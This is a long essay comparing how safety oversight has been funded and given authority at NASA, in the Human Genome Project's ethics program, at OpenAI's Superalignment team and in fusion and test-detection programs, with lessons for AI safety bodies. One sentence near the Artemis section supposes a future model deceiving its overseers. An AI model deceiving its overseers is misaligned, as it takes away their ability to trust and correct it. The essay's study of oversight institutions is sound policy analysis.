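### Challenger and the silent safety program

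By the 1980s, the schedule pressure on NASA came from a target of 24 space shuttle flights a year by 1990. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, had advised against launching in the cold because it stiffened the rings. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the advice, and the company's managers withdrew it.

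Nobody thought to invite a safety engineer to that discussion. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident titled its chapter on safety "The Silent Safety Program" and found that the strong safety organization of the Apollo years had become ineffective. The chief engineer at headquarters, who was responsible for safety, had a staff of 20. One spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the director of reliability and quality reported to the official who oversaw shuttle hardware development.

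In 1983 the shuttle program also stopped requiring its project offices to report many flight safety problems to the managers above them. A safety director had proposed the change to simplify the system. The offices therefore told those managers less just before the O-ring problem got worse. Inspectors found damage in the booster's main joints on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the next sixteen. Marshall had the data, but its quality staff never put them together to look for a trend.

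Marshall had a formal way to stop a launch. After serious O-ring damage in 1985, it imposed a "launch constraint", which barred further flights until the problem was resolved or the constraint was waived. The booster project manager could waive it and did so for every subsequent flight, including Challenger's. Officials outside Marshall did not know it existed. The constraint failed to protect the crew because the manager who could waive it was also responsible for keeping the boosters on schedule.

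Years of successful flights had made the risk easier to dismiss. Richard Feynman, who had worked at Los Alamos during the war and later served on the commission, reported that some engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Assuming the flights were independent and the risk was constant,

chance of 24 successes = (1 − risk per flight)²⁴

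The chance of the 24 successful flights before Challenger was 79 percent if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and almost 100 percent if it was 1 in 100,000. The record therefore provided little evidence about which estimate was right. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two vehicles, or about 1 in 68.

### Columbia and the technical authority

NASA created a new safety office at headquarters after Challenger, but the centers' safety staff still got most of their money from the programs they checked. In January 2003, NASA was rushing to finish the main part of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and had given managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. That month, a piece of insulating foam hit Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for military cameras or satellites to photograph the damage, but managers did not pursue the requests. Foam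 had hit shuttles many times before without causing a disaster. Columbia broke apart on its return on February 1, killing all seven astronauts aboard.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found only "the vestiges of a once robust systems safety program", though it had expected a vigorous safety organization, quite different from the one of 1986. Safety staff attended the important meetings about the foam but stayed passive. The board also found that engineers had to prove the damage was dangerous, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. This was especially hard because the engineers needed pictures of the damage as proof, and managers controlled whether they got them.

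The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority with no responsibility for the shuttle's schedule or costs. Board member Stephen Turcotte told FlightGlobal that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins." Under the recommendation, published by Spaceflight Now, only the authority could grant waivers to technical standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, analyze hazards and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly.

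NASA took much of this advice. It created an Engineering and Safety Center that did its own tests and reviews, and then a technical authority under the agency's chief engineer. The chief engineer appointed senior engineers who controlled technical requirements and did not depend on program managers for their pay. SpaceRef reported in 2005 that the task group reviewing NASA's preparations to fly again had found that the agency met the intent of the board's management recommendations.

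In 2006 Michael Griffin, NASA's new administrator, moved the authority into the field centers and divided it among engineering, safety and medical officials. Their funding still came from outside the programs. Under the rules that followed, engineers had to judge the technical case for taking a safety risk, safety officials had to find the risk acceptable, and the people facing it had to consent. The program manager then formally accepted the risk. This kept the technical experts close to the work, but it separated them from the programs less than the board had proposed, because center directors depend on large programs to keep their staff employed.

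### What advice lacks

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had warned about the shuttle before the Columbia accident. In 2001 NASA changed the panel's charter and removed five of its nine members. Some of those removed thought the agency was punishing them for criticism, but NASA said it wanted younger members with newer skills. Richard Blomberg, who had recently chaired the panel, told Congress in April 2002 that he had never been so worried about the shuttle's safety. He was mostly worried about later years rather than the next few flights, which made it easier to postpone a response.

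In September 2003 all nine members of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel resigned after the accident board and members of Congress criticized the panel as ineffective. NASA appointed new members, and in 2005 Congress required the panel to report directly to it every year as well as to NASA. The panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) still cites that law. Reporting to Congress makes it harder for an administrator to suppress a warning, but a launch can go ahead even if everyone on the panel objects.

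A safety official who can only advise has to persuade the program manager to delay a launch, but one who can withhold a required approval can hold the launch until they are satisfied or someone senior to both takes responsibility for overruling them. To use that power, the official also needs independent funding and early information, because an official who cannot investigate a problem may never know when to object. An AI safety body with the power to stop work would need the same funding and information.

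In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety opposed launching Discovery before further changes to the foam on its fuel tank. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. They did not press their objection because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew safely the next month. The two officials could not veto the launch, but because they objected, Griffin had to decide openly and explain why he would accept the risk. Before the Challenger launch in 1986, by contrast, Thiokol's engineers had raised their objection with managers who never told the top shuttle officials about it.

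### Artemis and the next landing date

NASA again has a deadline for landing astronauts on the Moon. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, wants the Artemis program to do it before President Trump leaves office in January 2029 and before China lands a crew. In February 2026 the advisory panel called the planned Artemis III landing high risk because it depended on too many things nobody had done before, including refueling SpaceX's Starship lander in space. *NASA Safety Panel Warns of "High Risk" for Artemis III* quotes the panel's warning that this "stacking of firsts" left less margin for error.

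Isaacman changed Artemis III into a test in Earth orbit, in line with the panel's advice to reconsider the mission. According to NASA, he said that the agency was already making changes and that the panel's report added urgency, so it is hard to know how much difference the advice made. The landing moved to Artemis IV, planned for 2028. *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the panel announced it would recommend reconsidering that mission too. NASA requires the lander to make one uncrewed landing and restart its engine, but not to show that it can fly back to lunar orbit, which astronauts would depend on it to do.

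The panel accepts some risky flights. It expressed confidence in NASA's preparations for Artemis II, which carried four astronauts around the Moon in April. The heat shield on the previous, uncrewed flight had lost more charred material than expected, so NASA changed Artemis II's return path to Earth. NASA (2026) found that the shield on Artemis II performed as expected. One good flight is encouraging, but the shuttle's early record shows that a few successes provide little evidence about the risk of a rare failure.

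The panel also worries about NASA's capacity to check its contractors. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* describes the panel's warning that budget cuts will reduce NASA's staff to its smallest size since 1960, while the agency increasingly buys flights as a service from companies that design and own the spacecraft. An engineer with formal power to withhold approval cannot use that power well without enough colleagues to examine a company's design.

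NASA has also been slow to classify some failures. Thrusters on Boeing's Starliner failed during its first crewed flight in 2024, and the two astronauts returned months later on another company's spacecraft. NASA did not classify the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, until February 2026. Isaacman said the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership, not hardware (Michigan Public, 2026). The panel has asked NASA to declare mishaps and close calls promptly. Classification can determine whether a safety process begins at all, as with the missing hazardous-test label in 1967.

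### Harms that have not happened yet

Operational safety offices have an advantage when they ask for money or time. After each fatal accident, investigators could examine the wreckage, reconstruct the sequence of events and identify specific faults to fix. The victims were public figures who worked for NASA, and their deaths stopped the program. NASA could show Congress that the new Apollo hatch opened quickly, that fires no longer spread through a mock-up, and that these changes would help the mission succeed.

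Researchers studying a harm that has never occurred have less bargaining power. If their work prevents the harm, an outsider sees the same result as if there had been no danger. They may need years to produce a useful answer, which may be that the program should not continue. A manager can cut their budget this year without causing a visible failure, while the same cut to a launch crew might delay a flight.

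NASA's history supports this argument even though its safety staff dealt with familiar machines. The agency knew about oxygen fires, damaged O-rings and falling foam before each one killed an Apollo or shuttle crew. Managers took the lack of a disaster as a reason to continue, and the agency made its strongest reforms after people died.

The AI Security Institute had records of its July 2026 incident to guide its new controls. Researchers studying whether a much more capable model could deceive its overseers have no comparable accident to investigate. They may have to ask for staff and compute while another team needs both to finish a model on time.

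## Reserved budgets: the Human Genome Project's ethics program and OpenAI's Superalignment team

A large program could reserve a fixed share of its budget for research on harms that have not happened yet, so that the researchers don't have to defend their funding at every budget meeting. The Human Genome Project was the first large American science program to try this. It set aside 3 percent of its budget, and later about 5 percent at one of its two agencies, to study the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of genetics. ELSI funding has continued for over thirty years. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on how to control future AI systems. The team lasted less than a year, and people familiar with its work say it never got close to that share.

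### A promise at a press conference

The planners of the Human Genome Project knew that genetic information could hurt people. An insurer might refuse to cover someone with a gene for a fatal disease, or an employer might refuse to hire them. American states had also sterilized tens of thousands of people under eugenics laws earlier in the century. In October 1988 James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, took charge of genome research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). At the press conference announcing this, he said the project would spend some of its money on these problems. He seems to have decided this on his own, in reply to a reporter's question.

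The Department of Energy, the project's other American sponsor, had made no such plan. Al Gore told one of its officials at a 1989 Senate hearing that setting money aside would signal how seriously to take the department. Hanna (1995), a policy consultant who assessed the ethics program in a volume for the Institute of Medicine, reports that Watson warned more bluntly that otherwise "Congress will chop your head off". The department agreed to set aside 3 percent.

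NIH also started at 3 percent and reached 5 percent in 1991. In 1993 Congress made 5 percent the legal minimum for NIH's genome center (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022, *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*). The center's director could spend less only by certifying that too few proposals had passed review. Watson had resigned before the law passed, so it bound his successors to the commitment he had made.

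### What the share came to

Hanna put the project's expected cost at about $3 billion over 15 years, of which 3 percent would be $90 million and 5 percent would be $150 million. The table compares the two agencies' actual ELSI spending through fiscal year 1999, according to Dolan and colleagues, with their genome budgets for the ten years from 1990.

| Agency | Genome budget, 1990–1999 | Spent on ELSI | Share |
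|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | About $1.44 billion | $58 million | 4.0% |
| Department of Energy | About $660 million | $18 million | 2.8% |
| Both | About $2.1 billion | $76 million | 3.6% |

The NIH genome center, which became the National Human Genome Research Institute in 1997, now applies the 5 percent to its research grants to outside scientists rather than to its total budget. In 2020 it spent about $22 million on ELSI, which was 5.1 percent of its $430 million in grants but less than 4 percent of its total budget of roughly $600 million. Applying the 5 percent to the total would have given ELSI about $8 million more that year.

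Most of the money went to university researchers who applied for grants. By September 1991 the NIH program had awarded 25 grants and funded ten conferences. Hanna noted that the first grants, worth nearly $900,000, went to eight white men who already specialized in genetics and ethics. The program later supported several university centers and paid to train new researchers. Training took up 18 percent of its budget in 2020.

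Grants were a slow way to influence decisions. After scientists found the gene for cystic fibrosis, laboratories could tell healthy people whether they were carriers who might pass the disease on. The program's advisers asked for trials of how people coped with such news, and in late 1991 NIH gave eight institutions a total of $1 million to run them. By early 1993 the test was much cheaper and more accurate, and much of the debate about using it had died down. Hanna expected the results to contribute little to policy, but she credited the trials with getting clinical researchers to measure psychological harm as well as medical safety, and other NIH institutes copied the practice.

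The program's best-known contribution to policy, its work toward the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, took even longer. Its advisers began working on genetic discrimination in the early 1990s, and in 1995 they and a breast cancer coalition published recommendations for keeping genetic information out of health insurance decisions. Congress did not pass the act until 2008. It bars health insurers and employers from using genetic information against people, but does not cover life or disability insurance. Patient groups and several members of Congress had campaigned for the law for over a decade, so ELSI researchers deserve only part of the credit.

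Its reserved share of the budget gave the ethics program no say over the sequencing itself. In 1990 NIH invited proposals on nine topics, including privacy, insurance and the history of eugenics, but none covered how fast the project should go or what it should do first. Hanna thought the program's basic flaw was that it had no authority over policy and no clear way to get its findings to people who did. A House committee reached a similar conclusion in 1992 and called for an independent body to do that job.

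The program also missed the project's first big political fight, over NIH's attempt to patent gene fragments. Watson opposed the patents, and the dispute contributed to his resignation in 1992. One member of the ELSI advisory group told Hanna that the group had assumed other genome staff were handling commercial questions. Hanna found only one grant, of $100,000, for directly studying the project's effects on science.

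### The working group and its director

NIH and the Department of Energy shared an ELSI working group, which advised both grant programs and tried to develop policy. Its first chair was Nancy Wexler, a clinical psychologist whose family had Huntington's disease. Watson insisted on including Jonathan Beckwith, a biologist who was skeptical of the whole project. But the genome center's director could dismiss members at will, and in 1993 Francis Collins, a geneticist, took that job.

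Lori Andrews, a law professor, succeeded Wexler in 1995. Early in 1996, Collins vetoed the group's plan for a book of essays on genetics and behavior. Andrews resigned that February, complaining that the center was interfering with the group's budget and its public positions. She also said Collins had begun to "stack" the group by giving a genome scientist a vote without asking the other members. Collins denied stopping anyone from expressing an opinion, but said there had to be "some limits to its autonomy because it is not a free-standing commission". He was right that the group was not legally free-standing, and its members objected to that status.

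The sociologist Troy Duster took over temporarily and asked for the group to become independent of the center. He also thought it absurd to spend 95 percent on the science and 5 percent on the consequences when researchers were learning to diagnose diseases much faster than doctors were learning to treat them. He raised the idea of a 50:50 split.

In April 1996 Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy appointed a committee to evaluate the program. The committee reported in December that the working group's responsibilities were "much too broad to be satisfied by any single body". It recommended that the group only plan and coordinate research grants, and that a new committee under the health secretary work on policy. The working group's remaining members resigned, and by 1997 the group no longer existed.

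Dolan and colleagues suggest that Collins may have used the review to get rid of a group that was setting its own agenda, or that the review may have moved policy work to bodies better placed to do it. The second interpretation has some support, because the health secretary set up a committee on genetic testing in 1998 and later committees had a broader remit. Seven part-time advisers could hardly have written national policy on insurance, employment and medicine. But the group's replacement at NIH mostly reviewed grants and suggested priorities. Whatever Collins intended, he and his colleague had chosen the people who judged their critics, and the agencies ended up with advisers who gave them less trouble.

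The 5 percent set-aside was never at risk during the dispute. Congress had protected the money but not the group that advised on how to use it, so the program could lose much of its independence while keeping its full budget.

### Celera turns sequencing into a race

In May 1998 Craig Venter, who had sequenced the gene fragments that NIH tried to patent, announced that he was starting a company to sequence the human genome within three years. The company, soon named Celera, planned to sell access to its data. The public project had been aiming to finish in 2005 and now risked looking slow and unnecessary.

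In October 1998 the Human Genome Project's leaders moved the deadline for a finished sequence up to 2003 and promised a rough draft by the end of 2001. A few months later they moved the draft deadline up to the spring of 2000. They had previously put accuracy ahead of speed, but now they concentrated money on a few large laboratories that could produce a draft quickly. Collins and Venter announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000, and the public project finished in April 2003.

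The October 1998 plan also included five goals for ELSI. The first was to examine the issues surrounding the completion of the sequence, which the same plan had moved forward by two years. ELSI's advisers had helped write those goals, but their job was to review and plan ELSI research, and they had no authority over the sequencing schedule. In early 2000, months before the draft sequence, they were still urging the Department of Energy to put more than one person in charge of its ELSI program.

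The reserved share protected ELSI's funding during the race. A director trying to beat Celera could not legally move the 5 percent to sequencing, and when Congress gave the project more money, ELSI was entitled to its part. But extra money could not shorten a three-year study to one year. President Clinton issued an order protecting federal employees from genetic discrimination in February 2000, while most other Americans waited until 2008 for a similar law. Useful genetic tests for common diseases took longer to arrive than many people had expected, so the delay probably did less harm than it could have.

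### Buying legitimacy or creating a field

Watson gave the program's critics their best evidence. *Grand Challenges in Global Health*, a paper on a later program of this kind, quotes him as saying of the share, "It kept us from being attacked." Andrews reported a worse remark, that Watson had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". Some observers called the money an "unavoidable political tax" on the science. On this view, the project's leaders paid a few percent to reassure Congress, and the ethicists they funded became less likely to ask whether the project was a good idea.

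Watson's behavior was more mixed than his jokes suggest. People who worked with him told Hanna he sincerely believed in the program. He pushed the working group to take on the cystic fibrosis trials, suggested that the program's share of the budget might rise to 10 percent, and insisted on appointing Beckwith, a skeptic. He would have had little reason to do these things if he only wanted cover.

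The criticism doesn't depend on his motives, because an ethics researcher who expects to apply to the genome institute again has a reason to choose questions the institute finds useful. The program's own advisers found in 2000 that it had funded few studies of the wider social effects of genetics. Dolan and two colleagues, all ELSI scholars, suspect that an updated review would show many projects designed to recruit the public for genetic research, and might also show gaps in work critical of genome science.

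The best reply is that the money created a field that barely existed before. Dolan and colleagues write that in 1990 there was virtually no literature on how to think through the social effects of a new technology. According to *Adapt or perish?* (Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij, 2014), the reserved share made NIH the world's largest public funder of bioethics research. *From reading to writing genomes* describes the share as a template for funders in the United States and abroad. The Dutch government, for example, reserved 4 percent of the €189 million it gave to genomics in 2001. ELSI research also contributed to a federal report used as evidence in the 2013 Supreme Court case that ended patents on naturally occurring human genes. Much of the genetics industry relied on such patents, so the program did not only serve its host.

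Both sides have a point. Reserving a share of the budget worked well for training people and building up knowledge over decades, but not for restraining the program that paid for it.

The 5 percent rule outlasted the Human Genome Project. The Department of Energy eventually closed its smaller ELSI program, but the rule still applied to the genome institute in 2026. In 2021 ELSI received $23 million out of $437 million in research grants. If grants have stayed near that level, the minimum is now about $22 million a year. However, ELSI could lose much of its money without anyone breaking the rule if the whole institute were cut or merged into another. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting NIH's budget by about 40 percent and merging the genome institute into a larger one. Congress did not adopt the proposal.

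### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on July 5, 2023, and gave it four years to find out how people could control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of the company and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, who had worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback. They planned to build an automated safety researcher about as good as a human one and then run it on vast amounts of compute, without which the plan could not work.

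OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team was never told how to calculate this. One of his sources listed possible meanings, including 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth.

These readings are further apart than they look, because the promise covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and the company was growing fast. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that its total compute doubled every year. Then

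share of total compute in year t = promised share of 2023 compute / 2^(t − 1)

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of 2023 compute every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5% of 2023 compute every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

Even on the most generous reading of OpenAI's promise, the team would have had only a fortieth of the company's compute by the fourth year. On the least generous reading, OpenAI could have kept the promise while giving the team almost nothing until 2026.

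About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything near 20 percent. Its compute came from the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for more between reviews. Tech Brew relays a later New Yorker report that the team got only 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and many feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But when Leike resigned, he said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", so the reports of a shortage are probably right even if the exact figures are uncertain.

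Most of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. One source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. The sources agreed that Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to argue for the team's share of compute. He stopped working with the team after the failed dismissal and announced his departure in May 2024. Leike resigned the same week, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups.

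The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, responded to Leike by promising rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, suggested that safety researchers might do better inside the main research division than apart from it, though he thought the critics had good reason to be skeptical. Researchers close to the main models can get their methods into products, as the InstructGPT team did. But they compete for compute directly with the people building the next model, and no longer have even a vague promise of reserved compute.

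### What came after Superalignment

OpenAI has reorganized its safety work repeatedly since then. Fortune (2024) reported in October that the company was disbanding its AGI Readiness team and moving the staff to other groups. A Mission Alignment team, which Gizmodo describes as the apparent successor to Superalignment, ended in February 2026. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist" and resigned in July.

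That month OpenAI also put its safety and research teams under one vice president, Mia Glaese, and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, noted that this was the second time in less than two years that the company had placed its safety organization under a research leader. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed further departures over the summer, including the company's head of ethics, who left after less than a year.

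The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. By both accounts, specialists in different groups now share the work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). It is therefore hard for outsiders to tell whether the team still exists, and harder to tell how much compute it has.

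In November 2026 OpenAI brought in outside assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, work on site to evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot has rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. The assessors have better access than most outsiders have had, but their task is to check OpenAI's work, while Superalignment's was to solve a research problem that might take years.

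### Accounts, timing and definitions

The ELSI share lasted mainly because Congress wrote it into law and anyone could check it. Appropriations are public, NIH publishes its grants, and a member of Congress could ask the director to explain a shortfall. Outsiders could not calculate 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured in July 2023 because they did not know the total, and the team that was supposed to receive it didn't know how to calculate it either. Superalignment also depended on Sutskever's standing inside the company, whereas the ELSI program kept its money after Watson left.

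A host that controls when funding or compute arrives can also make a reserved share much less useful without reducing it. The cystic fibrosis trials got their full $1 million, but too late to affect the main decisions. Compute loses value faster than grant money, because newer chips replace older ones and a safety method is most useful before the model it is meant for is finished. So a promise that lets the host deliver most of the compute at the end gives a safety team very little protection.

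The definition of safety may be the hardest part to fix. OpenAI's announcement said it expected "many teams to contribute" to the problem, so compute used elsewhere in the company could arguably count toward the 20 percent. If that included training models to follow instructions, OpenAI could have met much of its promise by improving its products. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said in August 2026 that new safety monitoring had added about 20 percent to its compute costs. That is a substantial expense with a real safety purpose, but it pays for watching existing models, so a company that counted it toward a 20 percent pledge could keep the pledge without doing any new safety research.

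An outside auditor could solve some of these problems if the promise named a fixed amount of compute for each quarter and listed what counted. A budget set as a percentage would still give the researchers an awkward incentive, whether it came from a company, a government project or an international body funded by a levy on AI spending, because it would rise and fall with the host's spending on capability. If they recommended that the host slow down, they would also be recommending a cut to their own funding.

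## Who pays and for what purpose: fusion, nuclear test detection and CERN

A reserved budget protects one part of a program from the rest, but the sponsor still decides what the program as a whole is for. Fusion energy, nuclear test detection and particle physics all became large state programs in the 1950s under different kinds of sponsor, so comparing them gives a rough test of how far the sponsor determines a program's purpose. The American nuclear weapons program has clearly shaped the laser fusion research it pays for. But the Pentagon's research agency paid for the science behind a nuclear test ban that many in the Pentagon opposed.

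### Two kinds of fusion

Atomic nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only if they stay very hot and close together for long enough. Magnetic confinement uses magnetic fields to hold a thin, hot gas of charged particles, called a plasma, usually in a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak. Inertial confinement crushes a tiny pellet of fuel, usually with lasers, so fast that the fuel burns before it can fly apart. A hydrogen bomb uses a similar principle on a far larger scale, so weapons designers are much more interested in inertial fusion than in magnetic fusion.

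The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all began magnetic fusion research in secret, partly because a fusion machine might also make material for bombs. By 1958 physicists had found the work much harder than they expected, and nobody could see an early military use for it. The three governments disclosed most of their research at a United Nations conference in Geneva that September. In 1969 a British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow, measured the plasma in a Soviet tokamak and confirmed that it was as hot as the Soviet physicists had claimed. Laboratories around the world then adopted the tokamak design.

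Inertial fusion stayed close to weapons work, and the US government kept much of the research on fuel pellets secret until 1993. By then the country had stopped test explosions of nuclear weapons and needed other ways to check its aging warheads. One was the National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore, which cost $3.5 billion. Its 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal can, and X-rays from the can crush the fuel pellet. Radiation compresses the fuel in a hydrogen bomb in much the same way. The can heats the pellet evenly but wastes much of the lasers' energy, which matters less to a weapons laboratory than it would to a power company.

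On December 5, 2022, a NIF pellet released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy after the lasers had delivered 2.05. Physics World's *National Ignition Facility demonstrates net fusion energy gain in world first* reported it as the first controlled fusion reaction to release more energy than it took to drive it. Physicists express the result as

target gain = fusion energy released / laser energy delivered

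In 2022, the National Ignition Facility (NIF) produced about 1.5 times as much fusion energy as its lasers delivered to the target. Its record, set on April 7, 2025, is 8.6 megajoules from 2.08, a gain of 4.13 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). But the lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so even the record shot returned only about 3 percent of that energy. NIF also fires about once a day, while a power plant would need several shots a second.

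Most of the money came from the nuclear weapons budget, although much of the public excitement in 2022 was about clean energy. The first row of the table comes from the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The other two come from the department's *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, which covers the civilian program.

| Budget line | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (requested) |
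|---|---|---|---|
| Inertial fusion, in the weapons budget | $699.8 million | $829.0 million | $913.7 million |
| Civilian fusion research, total | $790.0 million | $805.7 million | $755.3 million |
| Part of the civilian total for ITER | $200.0 million | $170.7 million | $77.5 million |

The civilian program supports inertial fusion energy from a budget line of about $142 million in 2026, which also pays for tokamaks and other designs. The weapons program therefore has far more influence over what the country's main fusion laser does. Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, told the laser's users that a recent high-energy shot had supported the "survivability" certification of a new warhead, the W87-1. This certification concerns whether a warhead would still work after exposure to radiation from other nuclear explosions. He also reported the laser's first experiment on weapons-grade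 plutonium. Astronomers get some time on the laser too, to study conditions inside white dwarfs and near black holes.

In April 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, approved an upgrade that would raise the laser's energy from 2.2 to 2.6 megajoules. NNSA (2026) justified the upgrade by the need to assess and modernize the weapons stockpile. Brunton expects yields above 30 megajoules once the upgrade is running in 2032. A company designing power plants would also like such yields, but it could not count on the weapons program to study the questions it needs answered.

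NIF is strong evidence that a sponsor shapes research, but the weapons program chose a field that already suited its needs rather than taking over a civilian project. It was also more patient than an energy investor might have been. NIF missed its target of achieving ignition by 2012, and Livermore soon dropped a plan for a power plant based on it, but the weapons program kept the laser running because its experiments were useful even without ignition. The hope of civilian fusion power survived as a by-product of this military work, and private companies are now trying to build on the results. ABC7 San Francisco's *World's 1st fusion factory in Livermore aims to be clean energy source* (2026) describes Inertia, a local company that wants to put laser fusion on the power grid. Another company, Pacific Fusion, signed a cooperation agreement with the weapons agency in August, according to NNSA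 (2026).

### ITER: a peaceful purpose with distant results

Magnetic fusion had no sponsor of that kind, and its largest project, ITER, began as a diplomatic initiative. At their 1985 summit in Geneva, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev called for international cooperation on fusion energy. ITER's seven members are now the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Article 20 of their agreement requires them to use anything they receive or develop through the project "solely for peaceful purposes". It does not restrict how they use technology they develop independently.

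Europe pays about 45 percent of ITER's construction cost, and each other member pays about 9 percent. Members mostly contribute parts rather than money, because each wants its own companies to learn how to build them. The vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the plasma, consists of nine sectors made in Europe and South Korea. Europe delivered its last one in October 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). Dividing the work has kept rival governments involved, but it has made the machine harder to assemble, because the central organization can't simply switch suppliers when a part is late or doesn't fit. Nobody has a reliable figure for the total cost, since each member pays its own manufacturers.

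ITER was supposed to produce its first plasma in 2025, but engineers found defects in delivered parts, and in early 2022 the French nuclear regulator briefly stopped assembly over concerns about radiation shielding. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* describes the new schedule, in which research begins in 2034 and the machine reaches full plasma current in 2036. Operation with deuterium and tritium, the forms of hydrogen a power plant would burn, follows in 2039. European auditors now estimate Europe's share of the cost at €25.8 billion.

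ITER's leaders handled their deadline differently from NASA's shuttle managers. They abandoned the 2025 date because, according to Nuclear Engineering International, meeting it would have meant running a machine with known, unrepaired defects. They also replaced the planned beryllium lining with tungsten, at considerable expense, to avoid damage later. These were sound decisions, and they were easier to make because no rival was about to finish first and no member was relying on ITER for electricity. The regulator's power to stop work probably helped too. Assembly has gone better since, and World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that workers had installed the sixth of nine sections almost six months early.

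ITER has kept its civilian purpose for two decades, and its members have stayed together through serious conflicts. Russia still has a role despite the EU's sanctions, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026). The peaceful-use clause may have helped, but it has never been seriously tested. A tokamak experiment offers little to a weapons designer, and a member could do military fusion research at home, as the United States does at Livermore. Any profit was also decades away, so governments could share results without giving up much.

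That second condition is changing. The Department of Energy asked Congress to cut its ITER contribution by more than half for 2027, to supply hardware but no cash, and to reassess how the project fits American strategy. It also asked for 35 percent more for partnerships with private companies. Four of the companies it supports have raised over $386 million in new private money, compared with an initial federal commitment of $46 million. *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026) describes a European plan to have rules and finance ready for commercial fusion plants by 2034, the year ITER is due to start research.

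The delays are another good reason for Washington to reconsider ITER, and Congress may not accept the cut. But the timing suggests that fusion research stayed cooperative more because results were far off than because of the treaty. The members are still using fusion for peaceful purposes, as they promised, but they made no commitment to keep funding a shared machine once their own companies had something to sell.

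### Project Vela

Research on detecting secret nuclear tests is the closest precedent for a large state research program with a protective aim. In the late 1950s the nuclear powers were negotiating a ban on testing, and each wanted a way to catch the others cheating. Aircraft could collect fallout from explosions in the air, but an underground explosion looks much like a small earthquake on a seismograph.

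In August 1958 experts from both sides of the Cold War agreed in Geneva that about 170 land stations and ten ships could identify underground explosions as small as 5 kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. American tests in Nevada that fall produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed, so such a network would miss more explosions. Soviet negotiators suspected the Americans of looking for an excuse to avoid a treaty. A panel of scientists advising the White House concluded that seismology was too small and poorly equipped to settle the matter, and recommended a major research effort.

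The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) took on nuclear test detection in September 1959 as Project Vela. One part dealt with underground explosions, another with ground instruments to detect explosions high in the atmosphere or in space, and a third with satellites. American funding for seismology grew about thirtyfold in two years. By the early 1970s ARPA had spent roughly $250 million on the underground part alone. It paid for an array of 525 seismometers in Montana and for several nuclear explosions set off to study their signals.

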